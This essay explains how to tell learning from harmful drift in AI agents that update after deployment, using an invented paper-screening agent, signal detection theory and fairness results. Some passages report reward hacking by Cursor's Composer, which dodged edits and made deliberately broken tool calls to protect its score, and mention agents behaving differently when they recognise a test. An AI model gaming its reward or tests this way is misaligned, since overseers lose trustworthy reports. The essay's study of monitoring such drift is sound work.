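# Telling learning from harmful drift in AI agents that keep updating after deployment

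## Agents that keep changing, and what can move their scores

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often by calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor. Many agents now keep changing after the developer has trained, tested and released them, instead of staying the same until the next version. They save notes on past jobs and read them later, and at least one company retrains a model on its users' reactions several times a day.

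A *persistent agent* is an AI system that works over many sessions and carries something from earlier ones into later ones. Its *state* is everything it carries forward that can affect its next answer: the text the model is currently processing (its context), stored memory, notes, tools, and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. As its state changes, the agent may get better or worse at its job, and someone who looks only at its output can easily mistake one for the other.

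An agent might screen biology, economics and psychology papers for a publisher, passing each one or flagging it to a human editor as probably flawed. It stores every decision with its reasons, and before it judges a new paper it looks up its decisions on similar ones. The editor fears that the agent may become too strict with one field. For example, it might flag a few psychology papers for small samples, retrieve those decisions whenever another psychology paper arrives, and end up flagging sound work. The editor also fears that the agent may grow lax about a flaw it has met many times, such as authors testing twenty hypotheses and reporting only the one that worked, because its memory is full of decisions to pass such papers.

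This agent is invented, but *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) simulates something close to it. Three AI reviewers with different personas assess each paper, and an area chair decides. After every round, each reviewer's Elo rating (a running score like a chess player's) changes, and the reviewer updates a short written memory that goes at the start of its next review prompt.

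### How an agent changes after release

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where the change takes place. A *frozen* system cannot adapt, so its answers to a given question come from the same distribution no matter who asks or when. Most deployed agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) are frozen. As Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe in *Position*, developers train them extensively and then hold them fixed.

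*In-context* learning lasts only for one session. The agent's earlier steps stay in the model's context and affect its later ones. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a paper-reviewing agent that works this way. As it investigates a paper, it updates a log of claims and open questions, which it uses to revise its earlier judgements.

A *storage-based* system, such as the screening agent, writes to an external store that outlasts the session. Anthropic sells developers agents that can keep this kind of memory. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced, as a research preview, a scheduled process named "dreaming" that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory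 while leaving the old one intact.

In a *parameter-based* system, the weights change after release (Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to the agent's architecture). Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and ships the result. Each cycle takes about five hours.

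An agent can change at more than one of these levels at once. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents as updates to the persistent state of the surrounding software, to the weights, or to both. Stored memory can also be separate for each customer, so two publishers that buy the same screening agent in January may have rather different agents by December.

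An agent's behaviour can change a lot while its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an agent as drawing its answer y from a probability distribution p(y | z, x), where x is the case in front of it and z is its state. The weights are only one part of z, so a new line in the agent's notes can also shift the distribution.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports an experiment with the video game Pokémon Red in which a single false note kept an agent from reaching its goal. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) explains that the player has to cross a cave from west to east. The model had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance stood on the eastern side, so each time it left the building it proceeded as if it had already crossed. With that note in its folder, the agent fell off the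 same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the verbatim log of the session and corrected the entry, and the agent reached the city in just under two thousand steps. Dreaming edits the notes but doesn't change the model's parameters, as TecnoAndroid's *Claude e il dreaming* points out. This is one case in a game, so it doesn't show how often a false note does this much damage.

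Memory can substantially raise an agent's average score. Anthropic's own figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, give its model Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on a database question-answering task. But memory can also carry errors forward. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *semantic drift*, in which repeated summarising distorts a fact, from *procedural drift*, in which the agent reinforces a poor way of working. In the screening agent, semantic drift might turn "three psychology papers had samples too small for the effect they claimed" into "psychology papers: samples too small". Procedural drift might produce a note that the check for multiple hypotheses rarely changes the verdict and can be skipped.

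Merely shortening the context can have a similar effect. Mint's *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate* cites research on agents that summarise their own history to save space. Across 1,323 episodes and seven model families, the rate at which agents broke their constraints rose from zero with the full text in context to 30% after summarising.

### Learning, harmful drift and input shift

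Here, *learning* means a change in the agent that makes its decisions more accurate by a standard fixed independently of the agent. *Harmful drift* is a change in the agent that makes its decisions less accurate by that standard, or that shifts errors onto some group of cases without evidence to justify it. *Input shift* is a change in the cases the agent receives, which can change its scores even if the agent stays the same.

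The second half of the definition of harmful drift covers changes that overall accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the agent screens 100 biology papers and 100 psychology papers and makes ten errors in each field. Months later, it makes four errors in biology and sixteen in psychology. Its overall accuracy is 90% both times, but four-fifths of the errors now affect psychologists, up from half.

One update can also make an agent better in some fields and worse in others. Pacchiardi and colleagues list "unbalanced specialisation" among the ways a learning system can go wrong, meaning that it becomes proficient in one domain at the expense of others. An agent that gains ten points in biology and loses three in psychology has learned overall but drifted in psychology, and a single score for all fields would show only the gain. Many changes are neither learning nor drift, such as when an agent writes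 longer reports or reorders its checks but reaches the same verdicts.

An agent can cause some of its own input shift. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes drift that comes from outside the model from a case in which the surroundings change only because the agent acted on them. In its experiment, an agent operates a web app, and whatever one step leaves behind becomes part of the next task. Something similar can happen at the publisher. If the agent flags every economics paper that lacks a robustness check, economists will start to add one or send their papers elsewhere. The papers that arrive in June will then be different, partly because of the agent. This still counts as input shift when interpreting June's score, because the change is in the papers.

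### Four things that can move a score

A score puts the agent's answers together with three other things:

score = the average, over cases x from the mix D, of J(y, c(x)), where the agent draws y from p(y | z, x)

Here D is the mix of cases, c(x) is the correct verdict on case x according to the standard, and J is the judge or test that compares the agent's answer with the correct one. Any measured score varies by chance, because the agent's answers differ from run to run. A score can also change because the agent (z), the mix of cases (D), the standard of correctness (c), or the judge or test (J) changed.

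The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose one psychology paper in ten is flawed, and in January the agent flags 80% of the flawed papers and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones, so it flags 17% of all psychology papers. By June that share has risen to 31%. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic holds generally.

| Psychology papers | Share that is flawed | Share of flawed papers the agent flags | Share of sound papers the agent flags | Share of all papers it flags |
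| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| June, if more papers are flawed | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| June, if the agent treats sound papers more harshly | 10% | 80% | 26% | 31% |

In the second row, the agent has not changed since January, and the higher flag rate is correct. In the third, what the editor feared has happened. The flag rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because it drops to 13% both if the agent now catches only 40% of flawed papers and if the share of flawed papers falls to about 4% because authors have improved their work.

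Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The January agent is right on 80% of flawed papers and 90% of sound ones, so its overall accuracy is 89% when 10% of papers are flawed and 87% when 30% are. Accuracy falls two points because more of the papers are flawed, and those are harder for the agent, even though its state hasn't changed.

The standard for judging an agent can also change. Suppose that in March, psychology journals start requiring authors to share their data. A paper that doesn't share its data is then sound in February but flawed in April. An agent that has learned the rule will correctly flag many more psychology papers, though this looks like over-policing, while an agent that hasn't will make more mistakes. If the publisher still grades its test with February's answer key, the agent that learned the rule will get the lower score. Customer-service agents face this problem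 all the time, because businesses don't time their policy changes to match model updates. *CARE* (2026) handles it by judging each recorded failure against the version of the operating procedure that applied when the agent was working. A publisher could do the same by dating every rule and every paper.

So whether an agent behaves differently from before doesn't show whether it now performs well. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. Afterwards, an agent whose memory only ever added entries scored 0.21, below the 0.31 of an agent with no memory. Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that agents that still receive a reward signal after release should keep learning, because their environment keeps changing. Their examples are systems that get plentiful feedback, such as recommendation engines and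 coding assistants. A screening agent is in a weaker position, since nobody may ever tell it that a paper it passed was flawed.

The last source of score changes is the judge or the test. The publisher may replace the person or model that marks the agent's verdicts, and a stricter marker lowers the score of an unchanged agent. Tests also go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor calibrated on the released version may raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, and may miss new kinds of failure. If the agent has stored last month's test papers and their verdicts, its score may rise this month only because it remembers them.

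### Who fixes the standard

All of this needs a correct verdict from a source other than the agent. A small demonstration by the data company Snowflake illustrates this need, although it uses synthetic data and comes from the vendor. In Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a sales agent counts 5,734 orders over six months without memory and 5,451 with it. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which count is correct. The second is correct because the business treats orders from its internal channel as test data. The model had drafted a question about such orders after a user complained, and a human who owned that part of the business supplied the rule and approved it for storage.

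When an agent's own behaviour can affect how it is scored, an unwanted change can count as an improvement under the reward. The Composer team saw this twice. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen precipitously without intervention; the team caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Earlier, the team had discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its score.

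The screening agent could also improve its score without screening better if the publisher checked only the papers it flagged, because it could pass every doubtful one. Scoring the agent against its own past decisions would be worse. That would treat consistency as accuracy, so decisions that followed a bias already in the agent's memory would be marked correct.

Specialists in each field should therefore set the standard. They write down what counts as a flaw and judge whether each test paper is flawed, without seeing the agent's verdicts. They may revise the standard when their field's rules change. The standard is independent in the sense that the agent cannot alter it through its decisions or its memory. Where specialists disagree about whether something is a flaw, there is no single accuracy to measure, and the publisher has to say whose judgement it is using.

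Some products already include part of this separation. Anthropic's agent platform lets the user write a rubric, which a separate grader applies in its own context, away from the agent's reasoning. This stops the agent from persuading the grader, but it doesn't fix a bad rubric. Anthropic describes one customer, a writing service, that scores drafts against editorial principles retrieved from memory. This is safe only as long as the drafting agents cannot rewrite that part of the memory. Mint's column recommends keeping the agent's mandate and a held-back set of its original tasks outside the agent's memory. Lam and colleagues similarly argue that the process that updates a memory should not also govern it.

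## Why one test result cannot show a direction

Once specialists have fixed the standard, a publisher can run the screening agent on papers with known verdicts and get a fair score for that day, but that score won't show whether the agent is getting better or worse. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study a learning agent's *trajectory*, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change over sessions. Evaluators currently rely on *snapshot tests*, in which they test the agent at one moment and assume the result holds from then on. The paper reports no experiment, so its claims about how agents behave over months need support from elsewhere.

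### Three agents that score 80

Suppose three publishers each test their agent at release and again six months later, using the same set of papers, half from biology and half from psychology. The score is the percentage of correct verdicts. The numbers are invented and leave out chance variation.

| Agent | Score at release | Score at month six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 80 |
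| C, all papers | 80 | 80 |
| C, biology only | 80 | 90 |
| C, psychology only | 80 | 70 |

A publisher that tested only in month six would see 80 in all three cases. But agent A has learned and agent B has drifted, so A's publisher should keep the new memory and B's should probably restore the old one. Agent C's total is the same both times, so even a publisher that tested twice would miss the change unless it scored each field separately. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) make a related argument for using profiles rather than totals, also without an experiment. They point out that a model with the higher total may still be a worse judge of its own certainty or easier to sway.

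Agent A's two results show that it improved over the six months, but not whether it is still improving. It might have reached 80 in the second month and stayed there, or climbed to 88 and begun to fall. An agent can also get worse and recover between two tests. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) calls one such temporary loss the "stability gap", and warns that a learning agent can pick up undesirable behaviour unnoticed when tests are sparse.

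Averaging over many copies of an agent can hide losses, just as averaging over fields can. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, had agents practise one kind of trading task and then three other kinds, and tested read-only copies on the first kind before and after the switch. Agents using a learning method called SkillOpt got worse at the first task in 20.8% of runs, slightly less often than agents that kept nothing from one task to the next (23.6%). But when the SkillOpt agents got worse, they lost 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the others. SkillOpt also raised the average score on new tasks similar to the practised ones, so a publisher looking only at that average would have judged the method favourably.

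### What a release test leaves out

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the agent's state z as changing after each interaction. With a single counter t for interactions, this is:

z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)

As before, x is the case and y is the agent's answer. The agent receives feedback r, and U is how it updates itself, such as its rules for writing and pruning notes.

The state is too large to compare directly, and it takes a different form in each system. The paper therefore uses a *behavioural profile* b, a much shorter description of the agent. The profile covers capabilities (what the agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). For the screening agent, b might include its skill at spotting statistical errors in each field and its readiness to flag a doubtful paper. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers describe people by fairly stable traits instead of by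 everything that has happened to them. A profile can't predict everything the agent does, because it leaves out particular facts the agent has stored, as well as its tools and permissions, and any of these can change its behaviour in a given case.

A release test estimates the first profile, b_0. The later profiles also depend on U and on inputs and feedback that don't exist yet. Two agents with identical memories today can behave differently later because one rewrites its notes every night and the other only adds to them.

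Two publishers' copies of the same agent can also come to behave differently, even if both score 80 in January. Suppose editors at one publisher overturn many of the psychology flags and tell the agent why, while editors at the other accept the flags without reading the papers. By June, the first copy may flag fewer sound psychology papers than it did in January, and the second may flag more. The vendor's release test then no longer describes either copy, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Each copy's influence on the papers it receives can widen the gap.

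The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives an invented example in which the weights change. A coding assistant named CodeBot passes its release tests, including one of whether it refuses to write malware. Some users object to its refusals, many for legitimate reasons such as testing their own security. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it.

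That essay doesn't count stored memory as continual learning, because people can delete a bad document but can't reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues do count it. Their definition suits the screening agent better, because the publisher has to notice a harmful note's effect before it can delete the note.

### Mapping and forecasting

Testing every copy after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think it is infeasible for agents that change often and separately for each user. They set evaluators two goals instead. The first is to map the profiles an agent can reach and how likely each one is, which they call landscape characterisation. The second is to forecast how a particular copy will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

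Evaluators would make the map with a *trajectory elicitation sandbox*, a simulated deployment in which many copies of the agent work through long series of sessions in parallel. Evaluators can script the inputs, let simulated users react to the agent's answers, or let the agent choose its own next step. At regular intervals, they switch learning off and test each copy. A vendor could put 300 copies of the screening agent through a simulated year, varying the order of the papers and the habits of the editors, and count how many become too strict with psychology papers. However, an agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently in it.

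Evaluators can also use these runs to train a *predictive monitor*, a model that estimates a deployed copy's profile some number of steps ahead. Each run provides training examples made up of a state, the inputs that followed and the profile that evaluators measured later. The monitor's probabilities should match how often the predicted changes occur. For example, about one in five of the copies it gives a 20% chance of becoming too strict should become too strict. It should also warn when a copy is becoming harder to predict.

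Mapping estimates how likely normal work is to cause harmful drift, so it matters most for ordinary use. Forecasting matters most when someone is steering the agent on purpose, for example by submitting a series of papers designed to teach it to accept papers with a certain flaw.

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes an early method similar to these monitors. The method scores edits to the text files that guide an agent. It converts each file into a vector of numbers before and after the edit, then uses a linear model trained to recognise changes in one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data. It correctly identified the direction of change in 91.2% of 68 labelled edits. Scoring an existing edit is much easier than predicting what the agent will write in its own notes over the next six months.

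### Small differences that grow

A forecast needs similar starting points to lead to similar results. In a chaotic system they don't. A small gap d_0 between two states grows roughly exponentially:

d_t ≈ d_0 · e^{λt}

The growth rate λ is called a Lyapunov exponent. If the gap between two copies of the screening agent doubles every week, and evaluators can measure the starting point to within 0.1 points, the uncertainty reaches 10 points after about 6.6 weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 weeks. Weather forecasters face the same limit, although they know the governing equations well. Randomness in the agent's answers doesn't remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too.

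Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such behaviour plausible in learning agents but don't measure it. Experiments on language models show that it can happen over short runs. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five agents built on the same small model discuss health financing for 20 rounds. The model always chose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so a rerun reproduced the discussion exactly. They then slightly altered the model's internal state at single tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two most probable tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was much more probable than the others.

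Researchers continued 15 of the changed discussions to the end. All 15 kept differing in wording, four later differed in a preference or decision, and three ended with a different final decision. Because the researchers picked runs that had already changed, three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often final decisions would change in use. The result shows that an agent can pass an exact replay test and still be easily diverted.

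A difference can also stay hidden for a while. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes two runs of a reasoning model that start from slightly different internal states. At first, the runs produce identical tokens and the gap between their internal states shrinks. Then one token differs and the runs separate quickly. Because tokens are discrete, the paper could not reliably estimate the gap's overall growth rate.

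None of this shows whether a persistent agent's profile is chaotic. In 11 of the 15 continued discussions, the wording changed but the preferences and decisions didn't. A publisher mostly cares about rates over hundreds of papers, which may be steady even when the verdict on one borderline paper varies. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a random system's long-run statistics can be independent of its starting point, but this doesn't guarantee how the system will behave in any particular month.

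Chaos is easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Evaluators can demonstrate it with one pair of runs that start almost identically and end far apart, provided both runs use the same random choices so that chance doesn't explain the difference. Ruling it out would require a guarantee covering every state the agent might reach, because an agent that is stable in some states may be chaotic in others. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found three kinds of behaviour in language models when tiny rounding errors passed through the layers. For some inputs the output stayed identical to the last bit, for others rounding errors dominated it, and for still others real differences in the input outweighed the errors.

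### Several stable end states

An agent may also settle into one of several lasting patterns, depending on what it encounters early on. Such a pattern is an *attractor* in dynamical-systems theory, and the starting points that lead to it are its *basin*. One copy of the screening agent might become strict with psychology and another lenient, with each copy's pattern reinforced by the decisions it retrieves from memory. If all the simulated runs start in one basin, they will not show the other pattern.

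Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for end states in 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last answers fell into a region typical of that model, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable regions. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, some much more than others. This is evidence that conversations settle and that the partner affects where they settle. It isn't evidence that one model has several end states, since each model had a single broad region when debating itself. Ko and Geiping cite other work that comes closer to showing this, in which DeepSeek-V3 ended up in distinct clusters depending on the opening conversation. All of these results come from conversations, which are far shorter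 than months of deployment.

Randomness can free an agent from a shallow attractor. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) studied loops in which small language models repeat the same text. A loop becomes harder to escape the longer the model stays in it, until the difficulty levels off, and more random sampling makes escape more likely. If editors reward the screening agent for verdicts typical of its current pattern, however, they make that pattern harder to leave. Farid also cautions that a model's context never returns to an earlier state, because it grows with every token, so the term "attractor" applies only to the recent part of the generated text.

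A single run that settles somewhere new shows that another end state exists. Many good runs can't rule one out, but they do limit how common bad outcomes are likely to be. If none of 300 independent simulated runs ends badly, the true rate is probably below about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs). A vendor with 10,000 customers could still have about 100 bad copies. The limit also assumes that the customers' papers resemble the simulated ones, and an attacker would choose papers that don't. Still, many vendors could reasonably accept a 1% risk. They need a guarantee about every possible state only if a single bad copy would be intolerable.

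### Objections

Output filters check each answer for recognisable harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep them for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, but expect them to miss newly acquired tendencies or catch them too late. For example, a report from the screening agent that flags a psychology paper for its small sample looks normal, and the harm appears only when someone compares many such reports with the correct verdicts.

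Another objection is that release testing already explores what a system could become, because developers attack and fine-tune the system to see what it might do. The paper agrees that the aim is similar but argues that current practice ignores information about how people will use the system later. This seems to me a difference of degree, since a developer that simulates months of use before release is already doing much of what the paper asks for.

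The most practical objection comes from online learning, the older study of systems that learn one example at a time, where researchers can test a system fully after each learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. Their answer is convincing for a chatbot but much less so for the screening agent, which does one task in a few fields. Testing one copy on 300 papers a week takes 15,600 verdicts a year, which a publisher may well be able to afford. A vendor testing 10,000 copies this way would need 156 million verdicts a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns of agents learning from the tests themselves. The publisher can prevent this by testing a copy that can't write to memory.

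A more pessimistic objection is that no general-purpose learning agent can avoid chaos and multiple end states. The paper replies that nobody can know without trying, and it suggests some designs. One is a *contractive* update rule, which makes two copies that receive the same inputs more alike with every update. If each update shrinks the gap between them to 90% of its size, the copies become easy to forecast and reach the same end state. But a useful lesson that only one copy has learned is also part of that gap, and about half a percent of it would remain after 50 updates. Researchers at Aether, in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, leave open whether evaluators can overcome the obstacles. They favour agents whose memories are readable text that people can edit and roll back.

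### When ordinary snapshot tests are enough

Repeated snapshots are still useful, and the sandbox relies on them at intervals along each run. A series of ordinary tests is enough for many purposes if the publisher controls when the agent changes. The publisher can freeze the agent's memory for a month, prepare an updated version separately, test that version in every field and put it to work only if it passes. The result then describes the agent in use until the next update. Each copy needs its own tests, and the test papers must cover the decisions the publisher cares about.

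If the agent updates its memory every day and the publisher tests it monthly, the test results still show the direction so far, but the publisher may not notice a change for a month. This delay may be acceptable when a human editor reads every paper the agent flags, though the editor doesn't check papers the agent wrongly passes. It is harder to accept when the agent rejects papers by itself.

Testing each update before accepting it also slows learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a gate that rejects every update accepts no harmful ones, but the agent makes no progress. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, adding safeguards halved the rate of harmful accepted updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards did not improve predictions of which updates would help on unseen tasks, and reduced harm mainly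 by accepting fewer updates. A publisher that gates updates should therefore also test some of the updates it rejected, to find out how much learning it is giving up.

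## Telling sharper judgement from a shifted threshold

Suppose a publisher tests its screening agent every month and finds that it now flags more of the flawed psychology papers. The agent may have become better at recognising flaws, or it may be flagging more papers whether or not they are flawed. Psychologists separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection among its other uses.

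### Hits, false alarms and two measures

The theory starts from two rates. The *hit rate* H is the share of flawed papers that the agent flags, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of sound papers that it flags. Measuring them requires test papers with known verdicts, because in daily work nobody checks most of the papers the agent passes.

The theory models the agent as giving each paper a number for how strong the signs of a flaw are. Flawed papers get higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound papers look more suspicious than some flawed ones. The agent flags every paper whose number exceeds its *threshold* (called the "criterion" in most of the literature). If it lowers the threshold, it catches more flawed papers but also flags more sound ones. It can raise H and lower F together only by reducing the overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the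 two groups' averages, relative to their spread.

Nobody can see these numbers, but H and F are enough to estimate both quantities if each group follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and the two curves have the same spread. The function z turns a proportion into a position on such a curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

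d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z and c are the theory's usual letters and no longer stand for the agent's state and the correct verdict. Sensitivity is d', and a value of 0 means the agent cannot tell flawed papers from sound ones. The threshold is c, measured from the point midway between the two groups. The agent needs more evidence to flag a paper when c is positive and less when c is negative. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

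### The screening agent after six months

The figures below are invented. At release, the agent has the same rates in every field and for every kind of flaw. The last column assumes one in ten test papers is flawed.

| | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release, everywhere | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 79% |
| Month six, biology | 0.80 | 0.12 | 2.02 | 0.17 | 87% |
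| Month six, psychology | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.35 | −0.32 | 66% |
| Month six, unreported hypotheses | 0.50 | 0.085 | 1.37 | 0.69 | 87% |

In biology the agent catches more flawed papers than before and flags fewer sound ones. Its sensitivity has risen and its threshold has hardly moved, so it has learned. In psychology it catches even more of the flawed papers, but it also flags 36% of the sound ones. It is no better than before at telling the two apart and now flags papers on less evidence, which is the over-policing the editor feared.

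On a test made up only of flawed papers, the agent would appear to have improved most in psychology, with a gain of 14 points compared with 10 in biology. A publisher relying on that test might even copy the agent's psychology notes into its biology memory.

The last row covers papers whose authors tested many hypotheses and reported only the one that worked. A hit means the agent flags a paper that has this flaw, and a false alarm means it flags one that doesn't. The agent now misses half of the flawed papers, but it also raises fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity is the same as at release, so it still recognises the flaw as well as it did then but has become lax about reporting it.

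To fill in that row, the publisher has to record the agent's reasons as well as its verdicts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this in testing whether language-model reviewers notice a clause that is no longer in force. It counts a catch only if the reviewer names the right clause and gives the right reason. Its main score is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags everything would catch every fault but be useless.

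That score is much better than the catch rate alone, but Stanislaw and Todorov point out that it still mixes sensitivity with threshold. For the unreported hypotheses, H − F falls from 0.50 to about 0.42, which looks like a loss of skill. The publisher needs to know which of the two changed, because they call for different remedies. Factory quality inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in threshold, and that remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. The screening agent's trouble with unreported hypotheses also lies in its threshold, so teaching it more about them would probably do little. Removing from its memory some of the old decisions to pass such papers seems more promising.

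### Thresholds in language models

Language models that are about equally good at telling cases apart can have very different thresholds. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether models can tell when to call a tool. Two models had balanced accuracies (the average of H and 1 − F) of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

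The same researchers moved the threshold deliberately. They added a direction to a model's internal activations, then trained the model to imitate this altered version of itself. In four models, the training shifted the threshold without a significant change in sensitivity. When they trained on correct answers instead, sensitivity rose and the threshold also moved. A real agent will probably often change in both ways at once, so the publisher's results will probably be messier than those in the table.

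A threshold can also shift unintentionally. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check step-by-step solutions to math problems. In some runs, the context already held an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this earlier exchange lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

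To test whether the models had become more discerning, the researchers also gave them solutions that contained errors. Compared with runs that had no earlier exchange, the threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No change in sensitivity remained significant after the correction. Anyone who had looked only at false alarms would have concluded that the models' judgement had improved, but the experiment detected no such improvement.

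This is close to what the editor fears about repeated flaws, though the models had only one earlier exchange in context rather than months of stored decisions. The direction of the effect also varied between models. The researchers excluded two other models because their false-alarm rates hardly responded to changes in framing, and in one of those the earlier exchange raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

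### Comparing fields that differ in their share of flawed papers

An unchanged agent's flag rate can rise over time because more of the papers are flawed, and flag rates can differ between fields for the same reason. If 10% of biology papers and 30% of psychology papers are flawed, an agent with the release rates flags 25% of biology papers and 35% of psychology papers, although a sound paper has the same 20% chance of being flagged in either field. Forcing the flag rates to match would make the agent treat papers in the two fields differently. To flag only 25% of psychology papers with the same sensitivity, it would have to miss about 44% of the flawed ones instead of 30%.

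Counting the flags that editors overturn doesn't solve the problem. If q is the share of papers that are flawed, then:

share of flags that are correct = qH / (qH + (1 − q)F)

With the release rates, 28% of the biology flags and 60% of the psychology flags are correct. Editors would overturn far more of the biology flags and might conclude that the agent is too strict with biologists, although it treats sound papers in both fields the same way. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) describes the same conflict in tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose positive predictions are equally reliable for both cannot also have the same hit and false-alarm rates for both, unless it makes no false alarms.

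*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give probabilities. One condition is *calibration* within each field. For example, of the papers in a field that the agent gives a 30% chance of being flawed, 30% should be flawed. The other two conditions, which concern errors, are that flawed papers should get the same average score in every field, and that sound papers should also get the same average score in every field.

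A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Call the average score of flawed papers f and that of sound papers s. If the agent is calibrated, its average score over a whole field must equal the share of papers in that field that are flawed:

q·f + (1 − q)·s = q

This rearranges to s = q(1 − f + s). If f and s are the same in two fields but q differs, the equation can hold in both only if s is 0 and f is 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal. The theorem covers every method of scoring, including human judgement, so training the agent better will not remove the conflict.

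The publisher therefore has to choose between calibration and equal hit and false-alarm rates across fields. Equal rates protect authors, since a sound paper is then equally likely to be wrongly flagged in every field. Calibration is more useful to an editor who reads the highest-scoring papers first. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one over the other. In either case, a gap between fields isn't by itself evidence of drift. Comparing the agent's results in each field with its past results on the same test papers avoids the problem, because the share of flawed papers stays the same.

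Thresholds are also hard to compare between fields. The midpoint from which c is measured depends on the test papers, so if the psychology test contains subtler flaws than the biology test, the same c can reflect a different standard of evidence. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by building questions for which a rule computes the strength of the evidence. For example, the model has to decide whether to use a humidifier in rooms that range from very dry to dangerously wet. The rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal, and the threshold is the score at which the model answers yes half the time.

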